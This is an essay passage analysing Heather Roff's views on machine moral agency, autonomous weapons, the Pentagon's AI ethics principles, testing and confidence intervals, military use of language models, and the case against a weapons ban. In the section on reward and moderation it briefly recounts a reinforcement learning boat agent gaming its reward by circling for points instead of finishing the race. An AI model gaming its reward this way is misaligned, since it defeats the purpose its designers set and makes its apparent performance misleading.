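4. Humans control the system and define whether it is working properly.
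5. So it is a tool, with no rights or duties.
6. Tools bear no responsibility. Roff said it would defy common sense to try her Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, for murder because it had sucked up her cat.
7. So the people who decide to build, field and use the system are responsible for what it does.

The second step is too weak to support Roff's conclusion. Hume's point applies to humans too, and children also learn right from wrong by observing the world. If they can become moral agents, learning from data cannot by itself disqualify a machine. Designers can also supply the missing "ought", as Roff recommends. She told the Carnegie Council that a representative sample of how Americans treat minorities could be morally terrible, so designers should sometimes bias the data toward how people ought to behave. Yet in her essay she rejects a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, Thomas Donaldson and John Hooker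 to "anchor" a machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, arguing that the machine would still be learning from empirical cases.

Control does not seem to be the right test either. An army controls its soldiers and defines what counts as doing their job, but the soldiers are still responsible for their crimes. The fourth step also fits poorly with an earlier passage in the essay, where Roff cites the philosopher Stephen Cave on how powerful people have defined intelligence to exclude and dominate others.

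The Roomba example is more convincing. Blaming a Roomba would be pointless because it understands nothing about cats or blame, but that reason would not apply to a machine that did understand them.

The last step has a gap, because perhaps nobody is responsible. Roff had noticed this in the trolley paper, where she wrote that humans would have "at best, mediated and distanced (if any) responsibility" for a learning car far from its developers. Her conclusion is therefore most defensible for machines that people understand well enough to take responsibility for.

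### Risse and the "really dumb" machines

Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard who wrote for the same collection, thinks it is worth asking now what humans and superintelligent machines would owe each other. He has used the term "carbon chauvinism" for, roughly, the prejudice that only carbon-based creatures could have minds or moral standing.

Risse and Roff define intelligence similarly. Risse told the Carnegie Council in August 2019 that it is the ability to make predictions about the future and solve complex tasks. Roff calls AI a set of computational techniques for pursuing a goal, and measures its intelligence by how well it pursues that goal. Neither definition includes morality or consciousness.

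When the Carnegie Council asked Roff about Risse, she said that they disagreed about both the philosophy and the technology. She denied being a carbon chauvinist and said that humans have no magic quality. Her philosophical objection was that people barely understand agency or consciousness in themselves, and that a machine's mind would be so different from ours that nobody could recognise it. "How do you identify that? Is it going to tell you?" she asked. This is a good reason for doubt, but it also undermines her essay's claim that there will never be a moral machine, because nobody is in a position to say that if nobody could recognise one.

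Roff said of AI that "these systems are really dumb". They could tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs without knowing what either animal is, and a few stickers could make them classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. She considered the debate about machine agency a waste of time because it concerned hypothetical systems 10 to 50 years away, while existing ones raised pressing questions.

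That was reasonable to say about AI in 2019, but it is now badly out of date. By late 2026 AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not make them moral agents, since a machine could presumably prove theorems without being answerable for anything, and Roff's doubts about recognising a machine mind are as strong as before. But her practical case for leaving the question to later is now much weaker, and Risse's early start looks sensible.

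### Tanks, learning weapons and nuclear launch

Roff disagreed with the interviewer's assumption that anyone who thinks machines can never be moral must want to ban autonomous weapons. "A weapon is a tool," she said. If humans are the ones who must make the moral judgment, a machine's inability to make it does not settle whether a human may use the machine.

Her example is a commander who has good intelligence that there are tanks in an area. The commander marks a box by latitude and longitude and sends an autonomous weapon to attack the tanks inside it. Competent authorities have already reviewed the weapon, and the commander has judged whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate and taken precautions to limit it. Roff thinks such a weapon could be useful and, with the right testing, might reduce civilian casualties.

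Roff chose tanks because they are military objects and can be recognised as such by their appearance. Whether a person is a combatant, by contrast, depends on hostile intent, which can take countless forms, and she did not think anyone could train a machine to recognise it. She imagined a system that identifies a particular type of tank with 95 percent confidence.

What that number means in practice depends on what is in the box. Suppose the box contains 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the weapon recognises 95 percent of the tanks but also mistakes 5 percent of the civilian vehicles for tanks. It would then pick out nine or ten tanks and about ten civilian vehicles. If there were no civilian vehicles, the same weapon would make no such mistakes. The commander therefore has to know what else is in the box, which Roff's phrase "good intelligence there are tanks" does not quite cover.

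The first of Roff's two limits is on weapons that keep learning after an army has fielded them. Such a weapon might learn something outside its intended bounds, or pick up odd behaviour from other learning systems it meets, and nobody might notice until it was too late. Engineers had no adequate way to test for this. Roff's solution was to train the system and freeze it before fielding it. A frozen weapon can still fail in situations its training did not cover, but it is the same weapon the engineers tested, so it is fairer to hold people responsible for it. Roff presented this as a limit for "right now", and better testing could presumably lift it.

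Her second limit, which sounds permanent, is that she would not put AI "anywhere near the decision to launch nuclear weapons". In the interview she said only that it was a bad idea, but she had worked on the subject before. In July 2017 she took part in a Chatham House workshop on emerging technologies and nuclear weapons, and on 25 September she gave a public lecture at Trinity College, Cambridge, hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CRASSH, 2017).

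The American plan to modernise the nuclear arsenal, expected to cost over $1 trillion, included replacing communications equipment that still ran on 8-inch floppy disks. In *Nukes of Hazard*, Roff (2017) was concerned more with the risks this posed to command and control than with new warheads or missiles. She focused on automation and AI used for surveillance and warning, and as aids to decision-making.

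Both roles make it hard to say what counts as "near" a launch decision. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders a launch in response, a human has made the decision, but only in the sense that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue has made one. Roff and Moyes had rejected that sense. A rule that only kept AI away from the launch order would not address the dangers Roff lectured on. "Anywhere near" suggests she wanted a wider rule, though she did not say how wide.

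### Can a tool be practically wise?

Project Phronemos seems to contradict this view. Aristotle's practically wise person wants the right things and deserves praise for acting on them, so she is clearly a moral agent, while a tool could at most be clever. Roff may have changed her mind after the project, although she told the Carnegie Council in 2019 that her view of machine agency had "pretty much always" been the same.

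The best evidence of what she had in mind is *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020), a paper already under way in 2018. In it, Roff argued that a reinforcement learning system reasons like a crude utilitarian, for whom the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure. Both take a simple signal, reward or pleasure, as their guide to what is good and try to maximize it. The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel quotes the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020).

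Roff used it to explain why such systems go wrong. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle in one spot collecting points without finishing the race. Roff thinks utilitarians should find this familiar. Jeremy Bentham held that pushpin, a trivial game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure, so he would have no grounds for objecting to the boat's circling.

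The comparison works better for maximising than for utilitarianism as a whole. Utilitarianism takes everyone's welfare into account, whereas the boat was rewarded only for points, and designers could just as well deduct points for breaking a rule. But maximising is what Roff wanted to change. She suggested borrowing the virtue of moderation, so that a system could register that it has "had enough" reward. She gave no formula and admitted that the mathematics would be challenging. The simplest version would be to cap the reward at, say, 1,000 points, after which the boat would gain nothing by circling. Even this might not make a system moderate, because as long as it calculates some chance that it has fallen short of the cap, it can still go to extremes to reduce that chance.

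In the same paper, Roff says that a machine would not deserve moral praise just because its values matched her own. So she could consistently try to build a machine that behaves with moderation while denying that it has the virtue of moderation. If "practically wise" only describes how the machine behaves, Phronemos is compatible with her view that AI is not a moral agent.

It is harder to reconcile with her insistence in 2019 that designers of such machines have to tell them "what right looks like" in advance. The point of practical wisdom is to see what is right in situations that nobody foresaw, and a machine that only behaved wisely would still have to do that. Unlike people using a Roomba, its users would then be relying on its judgment in place of their own.

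## Pentagon principles, testing and doubts about a treaty

Roff left DeepMind in 2018 for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the US military. While there, she also served as a special governmental expert for the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Pentagon had asked the Board in July 2018 to propose ethical principles for AI. Her role gave her a chance to bring into military policy her view that humans are always responsible for what AI does.

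### The five principles

The Board's study took 15 months. Its members met experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and they heard from the public at the last two. (A government shutdown forced them to cancel the public session at Harvard.) The experts included retired generals, prominent AI researchers and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined a draft. On 31 October 2019 the Board voted to recommend the five principles in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*:

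- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how a system works and can audit its data, design and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has a well-defined domain of use, and engineers test its safety and security within that domain throughout its life.
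- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a human or an automatic mechanism can switch it off if it misbehaves.

The principles cover office software as well as weapons. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020, in a form that GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* calls "just about identical" to the Board's. In two important changes, the Pentagon kept its personnel responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI but dropped the word "outcomes", and it promised to minimise bias where the Board had wanted it to avoid bias. Dropping "outcomes" weakens the principle that Roff cared about most, because an officer who followed every rule for using a system could more easily disclaim an unforeseen result.

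Roff told the Carnegie Council that she was "the primary author" of the principles. She had made much the same claim in January 2022 at a Brookings panel, *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice*. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board credits the writing more widely, to "Dr. Roff and the subcommittee members", but names no other individual as a writer. The content also points to her. The Board defines AI much as she did in her essay "Power to the People", which it cites, and it notes that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time but are still the responsible agents. Her claim is therefore credible for the Board's text, although she was writing for a committee and the Pentagon edited the result.

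### Do the principles still apply?

The principles are still official policy, but they have lost much of their force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon implements them through a programme called Responsible AI.

That January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, had issued a new AI strategy that did not mention the five principles. In it Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" and ordered them to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles rest on a memorandum from an earlier secretary,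 so the board could probably waive them. The under secretary who runs the board also oversees the office in charge of Responsible AI.

Hegseth was blunter in a speech that month. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he declared, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", and redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the military uses securely and lawfully. The Board's principle of equity was about errors that hurt people, in combat and elsewhere, but Hegseth treated equity as a matter of diversity policy. A targeting system that mistook one ethnic group's civilians for fighters more often than another's would violate the Board's principle and also be a worse weapon.

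The Pentagon was not applying the principles to every AI project. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases the respondents said no requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, the working rules for carrying out the principles. In three cases they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are among the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. But Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials say projects do not always closely follow the guidelines. The office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon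 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

### The "boring part"

Roff had moved to CNA by the time of the Brookings panel in January 2022, where she stressed that she was speaking for herself, not her employer. Much of what she has said publicly since then concerns whether anyone can check that a military system does what it should.

The Board had distinguished verification, which establishes how well a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether it meets its users' needs in the most realistic conditions available. For example, a robot that recognises vehicles in daylight, as its contract requires, passes verification but fails validation if the unit that receives it fights mostly at night.

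Verification needs a specification, and Roff thinks nobody knows how to write a good one for autonomy. An engineer can require a radio to work within a certain frequency band and then measure whether it does. But an autonomous vehicle has a range of possible behaviours, and a requirement such as "keep a safe distance from civilians" does not specify what distance is safe at each speed, or what the vehicle should do when every route is too close. Roff told the Carnegie Council that existing standards for responsible AI do not help because they cover an organisation's procedures. A company can meet them by having a data policy and a way to report problems, whether or not its product works.

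Roff also said that the Pentagon has too few testers with the right skills, too little time on test ranges, and ranges that need modernising. The Board had recommended better testing in 2019, and she devoted much of the supporting document to testing.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, made an early attempt to turn the principles into a procedure. Jared Dunnmon, who led the work, told the Brookings panel that companies kept asking what the principles required them to do. His team wrote questions for each stage of a project, such as whether the developers had defined the task and measured how well people already did it. Roff praised the result but worried that an organisation built for speed would think only "Deploy, deploy, deploy", without asking whether the rest of the military could train people to use the system or make it work with older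 equipment. She cited the Ford Pinto as a warning. Ford rushed the car into production in the early 1970s and, by her account, found that compensating the victims of its fires would cost less than a recall.

Roff argued that somebody has to keep military robots running in "The 'Boring' Part of AI and Robots in War", one of the first posts in The AIs of March, a newsletter she started in May 2024. She was responding to the Pentagon's Replicator programme and to talk of putting a robot in every squad of Marines. Salt, sand and rust degrade sensors. A squad far from its base would need someone who could find the fault, get the part and check afterwards that the robot was behaving properly, which takes very different skills from those of a Navy SEAL. Sending the robot away for repair takes time and creates a supply line that the enemy can attack.

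This argument is weaker for the cheapest drones, which Replicator's planners expected to lose or abandon. A unit with a hundred of them can throw away a broken one, but first it has to notice that the drone is broken. A sensor fault that sends a weapon toward the wrong target may go unnoticed until the weapon strikes.

### From trust to confidence

Militaries often describe the aim of this testing as "trust". In "Trust but Verify", a 2018 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Roff and the philosopher David Danks distinguished two kinds of trust. The first depends only on whether a thing is predictable and reliable, and people can have it in a car or a rifle. The second, which people have in one another, depends on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks argued that a truly autonomous weapon would not be predictable enough for the first kind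 in the changing conditions of war, so soldiers would need the second. But the military's ways of buying weapons and training troops, they argued, gave soldiers no chance to develop it.

By 2024 she wanted people to stop using the word "trust". She told the Carnegie Council, "We don't 'trust' them. They are not individuals," and that September she published a newsletter post called "Why I Distrust the Word 'Trust'". One of her objections is that trust passes too easily from one party to another, so people who think a company's engineers are clever may trust whatever the company sells. She prefers "confidence", by which she means a statistical statement about how often a system fails under particular conditions.

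Suppose engineers run 400 trials of a weapon in a desert and it picks the wrong target in 20 of them. The observed failure rate, p, is 5 percent, but another 400 trials would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard approximation for the 95 percent confidence interval, where n is the number of trials, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 5 percent plus or minus about 2.1, or roughly 2.9 to 7.1 percent. The "95 percent" describes the method and not the weapon. If the engineers repeated the whole series many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true failure rate. A commander who needs a rate below 5 percent cannot conclude from this test that the weapon is good enough. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,600 trials, which is one reason the shortage of testers and ranges matters so much.

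Roff's change of vocabulary is an improvement because an interval can turn out to be too wide, whereas "trustworthy" can mean almost anything. It also fits her view of AI as a tool much better than the 2018 article's references to a weapon's beliefs and values. But it does not solve the problem that she and Danks raised, because the interval holds only for conditions like those of the test. Roff points out that a system trained in Mountain View, California, and moved from a desert to a jungle will be "seeing things" it has not seen before, and 400 desert trials are very little evidence of how it will do there. Measured confidence therefore works best for weapons with a narrow task in a familiar setting, which are the least autonomous ones.

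### Language models in the military

Roff was also sceptical of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the 2024 interview, she told the Carnegie Council that they might be of limited use for writing memos, if someone checked the results, and perhaps for psychological operations. She did not think their benefits in military operations would justify the costs, because the models made things up and an enemy might find ways to fool them. She also thought that technology companies were making promises to officials who lacked the knowledge to question them, and that the Pentagon would find it hard to stop once it had spent enough money.

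The Pentagon has since gone well beyond memos. In December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website that gave staff a version of Google's Gemini, and in January he said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join it. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the plan for Grok as part of a shift in who makes decisions. The January strategy calls for giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, at all levels of classification. Another project in the strategy would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

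These are mostly plans, and it is harder to tell what language models already do in combat. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, found in August that the US military mostly used narrow AI applications to help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These applications had greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. The finding covers military AI in general, so it does not show how much of the increase came from language models.

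Roff's low opinion of the models' abilities is out of date, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones she was describing. Her worry about testing has become more serious, because Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. The failure rates that testers measured for an old model may not apply to a new one, and a month is very little time to measure them again for every use, even with enough testers.

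She had also objected to the reasoning behind such deadlines. She argued that anyone who reasons "if I don't do it, someone else will" would do anything to stay ahead, and so has no real commitment to responsible AI. This goes a bit too far, since carmakers compete fiercely and still meet crash standards. But they do so largely because the law holds their rivals to the same ones, and no such law binds the militaries of the United States and China.

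### The V-1 and the case against a ban

A treaty could supply one, at least for autonomous weapons. Roff warned in her early work that these weapons would start an arms race, but by 2024 she doubted that a ban could work. She thought the CCW talks had gone over the same issues for a decade without real progress.

Her main example comes from 1944, when Germany was attacking England with the V-1, a pilotless jet-powered bomb. At first, the Allies' guns brought down fewer than a tenth of the bombs they engaged. That July, British commanders moved almost 1,000 guns to the coast, where the crews could make better use of new American equipment. Radar tracked an approaching bomb, and a computer worked out where to aim. The shell carried a proximity fuse, a small radio device that detonated it near the bomb. The guns became about four times as lethal.

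Roff calls this the first autonomous weapon in the modern sense, because people did little more than switch on the equipment and load the shells. She infers that a ban on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would outlaw missile defence, including Israel's Iron Dome, and probably anti-ship and cruise missiles, and she says "no state is going to sign up for that."

It is doubtful that the guns selected anything. Radar crews had to find a bomb and lock on to it before the machines tracked it and aimed the guns. Roff's question about whether "select" means "detect" applies here. The example also shows how much control people can keep over automatic fire. The guns defended a known strip of coast against unmanned bombs, and commanders gave the fighter planes a separate zone so that the gunners would not shoot them down. A sensible treaty could allow this use of automatic guns.

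The group Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots give more or less that reply. They want to prohibit systems that target people and systems that humans cannot meaningfully control. They would regulate other systems that sense a target and fire, for instance by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the length of time. Iron Dome, which shoots at rockets, could remain in use under these rules.

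Roff anticipated part of this. She complained that campaigners first said they were concerned only with future weapons, then had to make concessions as they learned how old the technology was. She also asked what would justify a ban on targeting people. If the reason is that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians, better data might one day solve that problem. If the reason is moral, campaigners can appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that invokes "the dictates of public conscience". She thought states would never accept a whole prohibition on that basis. She presented some of these arguments as devil's advocacy and said she sits "on the fence".

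Roff also asked why weapons reviews and the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks are not enough. This question is hard to reconcile with her views on testing. A reviewer needs evidence of how an autonomous weapon behaves before approving it, and she thinks militaries lack the people, test ranges and specifications to produce that evidence. Each state also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret.

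Her better argument is that the states that matter would stay out. Every country with nuclear weapons has refused to join the treaty that prohibits them, and many governments sign human rights treaties and then violate them. She expects more from agreements among allies to share information and technical standards. Campaigners answer that a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, but for years it restricted its use of them. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave that treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia. Agreements among allies have a worse problem, since they do nothing to restrain the other side in an arms race.

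The diplomatic record so far supports Roff's prediction. In 2023 the parties to the CCW told their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Most governments favour a binding treaty or at least further talks, but in November 2025 the United States and Russia were among the few to vote against a UN resolution on the subject. The CCW works by consensus, so either of them can block a treaty there. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as happened with landmines, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not sign it.
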